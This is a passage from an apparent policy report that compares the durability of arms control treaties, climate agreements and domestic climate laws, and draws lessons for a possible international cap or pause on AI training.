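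The 2023 law restricting withdrawal from NATO is an attempt to do so in advance. It also forbids spending public money on an unauthorised withdrawal. If a president defied it, Powell's condition would arguably be met. But no court has ruled on the law, and an earlier restriction failed. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory to observe military forces. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

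Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, or the Senate could attach the same condition when consenting to it. Either step would make withdrawal harder, because a president would have to break a specific law and risk losing in court, but it would not guarantee that the United States stayed in. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of its legislature the power to end treaties, but the Communist Party controls that body.

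Other countries do not have to wait for an American court to rule on a US withdrawal from a treaty. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites the Vienna Convention's rule that governments may ask for proof of authority when a withdrawal notice is not signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A president's signature would be enough, so China could treat the United States as having left while an American court was still hearing the case.

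A long notice period would give domestic courts time to rule on a withdrawal before it takes effect. In October 2016, South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. Had the notice period been four months, the withdrawal would have taken effect before the government revoked it.

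## Arms agreements that lapsed and arms agreements that held

Arms agreements resemble AI restraint more than most treaties in the survival statistics do, because a government that accepts one gives up something its military might want. Of the nine well-known cases below, six have ended and three still hold.

| Commitment | What governments gave up | Who ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
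| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships above national quotas | Japan, by notice in 1934 | 13 years, to December 1936 |
| SALT II (signed, never ratified) | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers above set totals | United States | 7 years, to November 1986 |
| ABM Treaty | Almost all defences against long-range missiles | United States, by notice in December 2001 | 30 years, to June 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Most uranium enrichment (Iran); sanctions (United States) | United States | 2 years, to May 2018 |
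| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States | 31 years, to August 2019 |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads above 1,550 | Expired; Russia had suspended it in 2023 | 15 years, to February 2026 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Nobody | 63 years so far |
| US renunciation of biological weapons | The whole offensive programme | Nobody | 57 years so far |
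| US nuclear test moratorium | All nuclear explosions | Nobody | 34 years so far |

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built. The treaty also limited the weight and gun size of ships that nobody had designed yet, which is why Finke considers it relevant to a cap on AI training. The navies then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty capped them in 1930.

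The 1930 London Naval Treaty split the Japanese navy, and a nationalist shot the prime minister whose government had signed it. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, which ended government by political parties. The admirals who wanted equality with Britain and the United States prevailed in the navy. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

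No member could leave the treaty before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, within days of the first deadline. The minimum term had lasted through the Depression and the conquest of Manchuria. A similar term starting in 2029 would run until 2042, two years longer than Plan A needs. But the fixed date gave opponents something to prepare for. Japanese naval propaganda warned for years of a "crisis of 1935–36", and work began on the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the permitted weight, before the treaty expired.

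### Three American withdrawals

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles, so that neither would need to keep adding missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. This limit was easy to accept because the defences of the time worked badly. The United States finished the one site it was allowed to keep, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

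By 2001 interceptors had improved, and North Korea and Iran were working on long-range missiles. That December President George W. Bush, who had campaigned on missile defence, gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. His predecessor, President Clinton, had signed a law making national missile defence official policy but had postponed deployment. The change of president therefore probably brought forward a conflict with the treaty that better technology had made likely.

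The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived Soviet cheating. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to demolish the radar.

Russia's threat did not deter Bush either. Moscow had said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would justify a Russian exit from START, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia stayed in START anyway and negotiated a further treaty with Bush. But it abandoned START II, which had never entered into force. A Chinese threat to resume AI development would be easier to believe, because China might want to do that in any case.

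Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but stayed in the treaty. President Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave. Sixteen days after the exit took effect, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia's violation gave Washington a legal case for leaving that its allies accepted. China, which had never joined the treaty, had meanwhile built a large force of such missiles, which gave the Pentagon a reason to want its own. It is hard to tell which of these mattered more in the decision to leave.

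The 2015 Iran deal collapsed mainly because the US presidency changed hands. Under it, a political commitment rather than a treaty, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and the United States lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, left it in May 2018. Iran observed the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. President Biden tried to restore the deal but failed. By then Iran had better centrifuges and experience running them, which a return to the old terms could not have removed.

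### What wars did

SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each, and later to 2,250. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, which never took place. The next president, Ronald Reagan, had campaigned against the treaty.

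Yet in 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and in 1985 he retired a missile submarine to stay within the limits. Reagan kept to the limits partly because the Soviet Union had missile production lines running and could have expanded its arsenal faster. Neither country observed the treaty perfectly, and the Soviet Union never made the reduction to 2,250. But the main ceilings survived an invasion, a change of party in the White House and the date in 1985 when the treaty would have expired. They ended in November 1986, when Reagan cited Soviet violations and deployed another bomber armed with cruise missiles, which put the United States over one of the limits.

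New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia each to make 18 short-notice inspections a year on the other's soil. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* reports that he justified the suspension by saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine.

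Putin still promised to keep to New START's numerical limits, and Russia apparently largely did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* cites the same assessment as finding, with high confidence, that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits.

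In both cases, war first disrupted cooperation, halting the Senate vote, the inspections and the data exchange, while the limits on weapons stayed roughly in place. Each government could do without inspectors for a while because satellites can count missile silos and submarines. New START went almost six years without an inspection. An AI agreement would be harder to verify without inspectors, because satellites can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. In Gan's main example, a country that secretly restarted AI development would need twelve months or less to catch up with a paused leader.

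Crises seem to make restraint easier when they leave people afraid of the weapons, and harder when they leave people more afraid of an enemy. The Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy reportedly thought had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, made both governments afraid of the weapons, and the Partial Test Ban followed ten months later. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made people more afraid of an enemy. After the 2001 attacks, Senate Democrats dropped a plan to restrict missile defence tests that would breach the ABM Treaty. An accident with an AI system might strengthen a pause, while a conflict over Taiwan would probably weaken it.

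### After New START

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have expired. After February 2026, the limits could continue only if the two governments made a new agreement or voluntarily kept to them.

In September 2025 Putin offered the second option, saying Russia would observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a new one, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, objected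 that the expired treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes him as calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The two sides had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. By October 2026 there was no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that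 they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

It is harder to establish whether either country has increased its deployed forces. *Гатилов* (Мамров, 2026), an article for a Russian state broadcaster, reports that Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in July that Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads directly, but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* think that each side could load hundreds more warheads onto existing missiles within a few years. Both countries may have kept to the old limits for a time after the treaty lapsed, as happened with SALT II, but outsiders cannot be sure without inspections.

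New START had a fixed term, so it could end without either country withdrawing. Biden was able to extend it because his administration and Moscow both wanted to, but Trump could later let its limits lapse by not answering a letter. An AI cap with a fixed term could also lapse through inaction.

China's build-up also weakened a bargain that China had never joined, much as Finke fears an outsider could weaken an AI treaty.

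### Three that held

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 still allowed governments to test nuclear weapons underground. Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising them a vigorous underground programme, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no member withdrew. The treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and it did little to hinder the weapons laboratories.

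In November 1969, President Nixon decided that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked nothing of other countries in return. His administration judged that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, that germs were too unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. A convention banning the weapons worldwide entered into force in 1975.

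The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66. American officials voiced suspicions for years, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The United States never resumed making biological weapons in response. No member has ever withdrawn from the convention, so judging it by withdrawals alone would make it look like a complete success, even though one of its leading members violated it for more than fifteen years. The United States could safely keep complying because a Soviet lead in anthrax did not threaten its nuclear deterrent, whereas a secret lead in AI might be a much greater threat.

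The third case had the weakest legal basis. Congress imposed a temporary halt to US nuclear testing in 1992, President Clinton extended it, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. The 1992 law let a president resume testing if another country tested after September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, but the US moratorium has lasted through six changes of party in the White House.

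The United States gave up little by stopping nuclear tests because it already had data from more than a thousand of them. Its laboratories also received large budgets to study ageing warheads through simulations and experiments, so the people with most reason to oppose the moratorium gained something from it. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up. A test ban preserves the advantage of the country that has already learned the most, but an AI pause would have the opposite effect, since the follower in Gan's model gains ground throughout a pause by the leader.

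The moratorium is now under more pressure than at any time since it began. In late October 2025, Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy does the testing, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions. His administration was more specific in August 2026, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing for explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

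The American allegation concerns an event at a Chinese test site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring data are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the claim. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could inspect the site. *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia still observes its moratorium but would respond to an American test.

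When Kimball spoke on 9 October 2026, the United States had still not resumed nuclear explosions. Its latest experiment used conventional explosives in a tunnel to improve detection of the kind of tests China is alleged to be hiding (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Four explanations

A change of government, a new technology, a rival's cheating and the military value of what a country gave up could each explain why some agreements ended.

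| Commitment | Change of government | Did new technology make leaving more attractive? | Cheating by others | Military value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, through violence | No | Some breaches | High for Japan |
| SALT II | Survived one | Little | Alleged | Moderate |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Yes | Corrected years earlier | High by 2001 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Yes | No | No | Low for the United States |
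| INF Treaty | Yes | Little | Yes | High, because of China |
| New START | Yes | Little | Inspections refused | High, because of China |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Survived nine in the US | No | Minor | Low |
| Biological weapons | Survived eight | Yes | Yes, on a huge scale | Low |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Survived six | No | Alleged | Low |

A change of government preceded five of the six endings, but the commitments that held went through more changes of government than the ones that ended. Moreover, Putin suspended New START after more than two decades as Russia's dominant leader. New leaders seem to end commitments their country already has some reason to leave and keep the others, even those they campaigned against.

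New technology clearly helped end only one of the agreements, the ABM Treaty. Genetic engineering made biological weapons potentially far more dangerous, but the United States did not go back to them. Simulation made nuclear tests less necessary.

Cheating is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether an arms agreement will last. The Soviet germ weapons programme, the largest known violation, did not end American restraint, while the Iran deal ended even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Obama stayed in the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, and Trump later withdrew over the same missile. An accusation of cheating seems to matter most when a government already wants to leave and needs a justification.

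The military value that parties gave up best matches which agreements lapsed and which held, with the Iran deal as the exception. But this column also depends most on judgement, because a weapon can seem valuable in hindsight simply because a government left a treaty to get it. Judgements made beforehand, such as Nixon's low opinion of germ weapons, are better evidence.

Chance could also produce a pattern like this. Excluding SALT II, which is hard to classify, five of the eight commitments ended. If four of the eight have high military value, and value had no effect on the outcome, all four would be among the five that ended in 5 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 7%. If four independent explanations were tried, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about one in four.

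The cases are even less useful for estimating a rate, because the result depends on which ones are included. The six commitments that ended lasted 99 years in total, which gives an annual hazard of 6.1%, almost the same as the forecast for Plan A. Including the three that held adds 154 years without an ending and lowers the hazard to 2.4%. A few cases can still disprove simple rules, such as the idea that a commitment needs ratification to last or that cheating always destroys it.

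### How AI differs

Arms limits usually save money. The naval treaty let governments spend less on shipbuilding, and there is no consumer market for nuclear explosions. Finance ministries and taxpayers therefore had reasons to support restraint. A cap on AI training would reduce income for companies, investors and customers as well as deny the armed forces an advantage, so Finke compares AI restraint with environmental agreements as well as arms control. Weapons makers also depend on governments to buy their products, whereas an AI company could use its commercial revenue to campaign for repeal.

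Each commitment that held left the government with a substitute: underground tests, nuclear weapons in place of biological weapons, and simulation in place of test explosions. For AI, the substitute would have to be systems below the training cap.

AI restraint looks more like the agreements that ended, judged by what countries would give up. Four of those six still lasted longer than the eleven years Plan A requires, but the temptation to leave them grew slowly. Missile defence took nearly thirty years to become attractive enough for the United States to abandon the ABM Treaty, whereas an AI company could offer a government a tempting new military system within a year or two of the start of a pause.

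## Climate commitments under changing governments

The record of climate commitments is a better guide than arms control to how well an expensive promise holds up under lobbying and changes of government, because oil and coal companies, like AI companies, can afford to campaign against restraint in election after election. The United States never withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, though many accounts of the climate record begin by saying it did so in 2001.

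### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only in rich countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, as VOA's *Point-Counterpoint* (2001) explained. Because the country had never joined, President George W. Bush's rejection of the protocol was a failure of adoption rather than of durability.

The U.S. Senate had made ratification of the Kyoto Protocol unlikely before negotiators finished it. In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set new limits for rich countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution passed 95–0 in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. An article in the Congressional Record (1997) pointed out that it was not binding, but 65 senators had sponsored it, and 34 are enough to block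 a treaty. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

In March 2001, Bush wrote that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). He also refused to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, though he had promised to as a candidate. He argued that such limits would push utilities from coal to gas and raise electricity prices when California was already short of power. Three months later, in *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (2001), he added that complying with Kyoto would mean layoffs and higher consumer prices. An American opponent of AI restraint could use the same arguments about domestic costs and unrestrained rivals. A deal that bound China from the start would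 answer the complaint about rivals, at least until some other country caught up.

Bush called the 95–0 vote a clear consensus against Kyoto, but some of the senators had wanted the talks to continue and produce a better treaty. Senator Byrd (2001) said in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* that he had urged the Bush administration to keep negotiating and was disappointed to see the United States on the sidelines. Senators who vote almost unanimously for AI restraint could similarly disagree about what they are voting for.

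Canada, unlike the United States, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. A Liberal government ratified it in 2002 and accepted a target of 6% below 1990 emissions, but emissions rose sharply, according to AFP's *Canada withdrawal from Kyoto is 'bad news'* (2011). The Conservatives took office in 2006, and their environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal in December 2011. He told Parliament that it only formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol. He also argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not bind the United States or China (IISD, 2011), and that staying in would have meant spending about C$14 billion on carbon credits from abroad (Curry and McCarthy, 2011).

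Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the five-year period over which members had to meet their targets. In a survival study, Canada's commitment would count as lasting almost eight years after the protocol entered into force in 2005, although the government stopped trying to keep it after about one. The time a commitment stays legally in force can therefore be a very poor measure of its durability. Kyoto's main penalty for missing a target was a tougher target in the next period, which a country could escape by leaving. An AI treaty whose penalties applied only to members would have the same defect.

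### Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country writes its own emissions plan and has no legal duty to achieve the target in it. President Obama could therefore argue that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and did not need the Senate's consent, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. In the last hours of the conference, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a binding duty might have required a Senate vote they would lose. Presidents avoid such votes because it is hard to get the Senate to agree on even obvious things, political scientist David Victor told Gustin in *Legal scholars debate whether Trump can actually withdraw from climate treaties*.

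A later president could also withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement on their own authority, so the main obstacle was the agreement's exit rule. A country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement had entered into force for it, and the withdrawal would take effect a year after the notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won his first presidential election.

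| Withdrawal | Announcement | Formal notice | Taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada from Kyoto | 12 December 2011 | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| United States from Paris, first time | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| United States from Paris, second time | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| United States from the UN climate convention | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

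Trump gave notice of withdrawal on the first day the Paris Agreement allowed, and the United States left the day after the 2020 election, which he lost to Joe Biden. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021, 107 days after the country had left. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the agreement's exit clause essentially muted the withdrawal's real impact.

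The United States did not formally leave the Paris Agreement until after the 2020 election, but its policy changed much sooner. When Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, he said the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day. He had already ordered a review of Obama's limits on power plant emissions, and he stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund for poorer countries. The late exit was also partly luck, because the United States could have left before the election if enough countries had ratified the agreement four months earlier.

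The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took about 12 months from announcement to exit, compared with 41 months for the first, because the three-year waiting period before a country can give notice runs only once after it joins. An AI treaty with the same exit rule, in force from early 2029, would keep the United States in until at least early 2033, after the three-year wait and one year's notice. A president who took office in January 2033 would face only the notice period and could leave by January 2034. The waiting period would have to recur to restrain each new president.

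### The underlying convention

The Paris Agreement was adopted under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved without opposition in 1992. The convention required little. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, the United States insisted that the convention's aim of returning rich countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 not be legally binding. The United States remained a member throughout George W. Bush's presidency and Trump's first term.

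On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the convention, which no other country has ever left, and from dozens of other bodies. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the official record of the notice. Until then the United States is legally a member, although it has stopped attending the annual conferences and, as Just Security notes, failed to submit its mandatory emissions report in 2025.

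Whether the president could do this alone is still an open question. Nevitt and Patel (2026) note in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that a federal court dismissed a challenge to Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, much as the Supreme Court had dismissed the Taiwan case. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would require the same kind of approval as joining it. No court has adopted his rule, and Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal to stand. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* that an environmental group was considering a lawsuit in January 2026. The law professor Curtis Bradley told Volcovici that Congress could forbid such withdrawals, as it did for NATO, but was unlikely to because climate policy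 was too polarised.

The Senate's unanimous support in 1992 did little to protect the convention 34 years later. By then, its defense depended on a Congress in which the parties were divided over climate policy.

The United States could rejoin the climate agreements nearly as easily as it left. A president who acted on taking office in January 2029 could return the country to the UN climate convention in 90 days and to the Paris Agreement 30 days later. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent would still authorise this. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, said in E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that no court has decided whether the withdrawal cancelled that consent. Opponents of an AI treaty who wanted to prevent a return could withdraw the country and then have the Senate repeal its consent.

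### What the withdrawals changed

American emissions are close to 20% below their 2005 level, according to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. Obama's target under the Paris Agreement was 26–28% below by 2025, so the country missed it. The shortfall does not show how much the withdrawals from the agreement contributed, because emissions depend on fuel prices, the weather, the economy and state laws as well as on federal policy. Comparing emissions before and after a withdrawal would be misleading, because the pandemic and the recovery from it made emissions fall by about a tenth in 2020, the year the United States left the agreement, and rise again in 2021, the year it returned.

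The coalition America Is All In and the University of Maryland estimate that existing state policies, market trends and cheaper technology could cut emissions by as much as 46% below 2005 levels by 2035. The Biden administration's target for that year was 61–66%. The gap of at least 15 percentage points roughly indicates how much federal reversal might reduce the cuts. However, the coalition campaigns for state action, so its estimate may be high, and the country might have missed the Biden target even under a president who supported it. If the federal government withdrew from an AI treaty, states could not compensate in the same way, because a state that capped training could not stop a company from training elsewhere.

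No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the UN climate convention, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference said in November 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* reports that the world would warm by slightly more than 2.5 degrees if countries carried out their national plans in full, whereas projections made before Paris exceeded 4 degrees. That improvement is partly due to cheaper solar panels and batteries rather than to the agreement.

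A country can also weaken its policies while staying in the agreement. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and the European Union moved to soften its ban on new petrol cars. Only about a dozen countries submitted their new climate plans by the February 2025 deadline. But the second American withdrawal notice came two weeks before that deadline, too late to explain many of the delays, and the governments that cut back had domestic reasons. The 2026 conference ended without an agreement, mainly because of a dispute over phasing out fossil fuels. A US delegation might have helped settle the dispute, but one sent by the Trump administration might have sided with the oil exporters.

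The damage to trust is the hardest effect to measure and possibly the most important for AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, told the 2026 conference that her party had assured other countries that Trump's first term was an aberration, and then he won again. Nevitt and Patel think the United States may find it much harder to regain credibility than membership. Schmidt estimated the harm from treaty exits in general, but nobody has estimated how much this loss of credibility has harmed the United States.

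Most members of the Paris Agreement had their own reasons to stay when the United States left, such as cleaner air or cheaper energy. An AI deal would depend more on American reliability, because China might have to dismantle facilities or reveal secrets in return for later American restraint. A Chinese government that had seen the United States join and leave Paris twice would probably want American concessions that were as hard to reverse as its own.

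### Three domestic laws

Australia put a price on carbon in July 2012, starting at A$23 a tonne. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, made repeal the centre of his campaign. He won in September 2013. The Senate rejected his repeal bills in March 2014, but newly elected senators took their seats in July and the repeal passed that month.

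The carbon price failed even though the government had compensated voters for it. The Australian Treasury expected it to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and planned average assistance of A$10.10 a week through tax cuts and higher benefits. Abbott promised to abolish the carbon price and keep most of the compensation, which was an even better offer. Plan A's dividend might likewise fail to protect its limits on AI, because an opponent could promise to keep most of the dividend and abolish the limits.

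Companies also had reason to plan for repeal. Hydro Tasmania, a state-owned generator that did not have to pay the carbon price, ran down its dams to sell more power while the price lasted. Electricity emissions fell under the carbon price and rose for a time after repeal. Because the extra hydro power was temporary, these changes overstate the effect a permanent price would have had. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank created alongside the carbon price, survived after a minor party whose votes Abbott needed insisted on keeping it.

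Britain's Climate Change Act passed in 2008 with only a handful of MPs voting against it, and it has survived changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024. It requires governments to set limits on national emissions for successive five-year periods, about twelve years in advance, with advice from an independent committee. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the Act's 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them.

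British emissions are now about half their 1990 level. Closing coal power stations accounts for much of the fall, and cheap gas had started to replace coal long before the Climate Change Act 2008. Governments have also weakened individual policies without changing the Act. In 2023, for example, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035.

The UK's Climate Change Act is still in force, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it, and Reform UK, which led many national polls that year, also rejects the net zero target. The next general election is due by August 2029. A simple majority in each house could repeal the Act, because a British Parliament cannot bind its successors. Cross-party agreement has protected the Act more than any legal obstacle has, but the Conservatives, who helped create that agreement, have now abandoned it.

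The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was an attempt at policy feedback. It gave companies and households tax credits for clean energy instead of taxing carbon. Battery and solar panel factories followed. By several counts, around three-quarters of the announced investment went to districts with Republican representatives, although no Republican had voted for the law. Supporters expected these representatives to defend the jobs in their districts.

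In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the energy tax credits. In July, the final bill to cut the credits passed the House by 218 votes to 214, with only two Republicans against. Two more Republican defections would have tied the vote and defeated the bill, so the signatories could easily have stopped it. But the bill also extended the tax cuts from Trump's first term, and shortening the credits helped pay for that extension.

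The 2025 law ended the $7,500 credit for buyers of new electric cars that September. Wind and solar projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits. An earlier House version would have given them only 60 days to start, but a few Republican senators obtained the longer period. Credits for nuclear power, energy storage and carbon capture mostly survived. Local benefits slowed the cuts and protected some industries, but did not preserve the earlier law as a whole.

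This was a hard test because the Inflation Reduction Act was less than three years old and many of the factories were not yet open. The same districts might have fought harder to keep it after ten years. But AI restraint would create far fewer jobs than the act did, and its opponents might also get a chance to undo it within three years.

The law's fate also depended on how it passed. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut the law. A regulatory cap on AI training would probably not qualify for that procedure, so repealing it would take the usual 60 Senate votes.

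### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its 198 parties have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. A party can leave by giving a year's notice after four years' membership. This rule is much like the Paris Agreement's, so it cannot explain why every party has stayed.

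Most members probably stayed because they had little to gain by leaving. Substitutes turned out to be cheap, and many electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards without CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the restrictions would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would exceed $1 trillion even if other countries did nothing. In terms of the earlier constructed example, B was so much larger than C that the United States would have kept its promise even with no reversal cost.

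Industry's position on CFC regulation changed as substitutes improved. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the research in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Once it had invested in substitutes, a worldwide ban would create customers for them. An AI company might similarly support a training cap if it had the best system below the cap and wanted to keep its rivals from selling anything better.

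The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, to keep them from profiting by staying out. The restrictions later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member increased the penalty for staying out, because outsiders lost another market. Richer countries also paid developing countries' costs through a fund and gave them ten extra years to comply.

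Trump's record suggests that the chemical industry's interests mattered more than the president's view of climate treaties. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, are powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020, the month after the United States first left the Paris Agreement, Trump signed a law to cut HFCs by 85% over fifteen years. Chemical companies that sold the next generation of substitutes supported it. The Senate approved a matching amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. In 2025 Trump's second administration proposed loosening some of the HFC deadlines, but the Montreal Protocol was not on his January 2026 list of bodies to leave.

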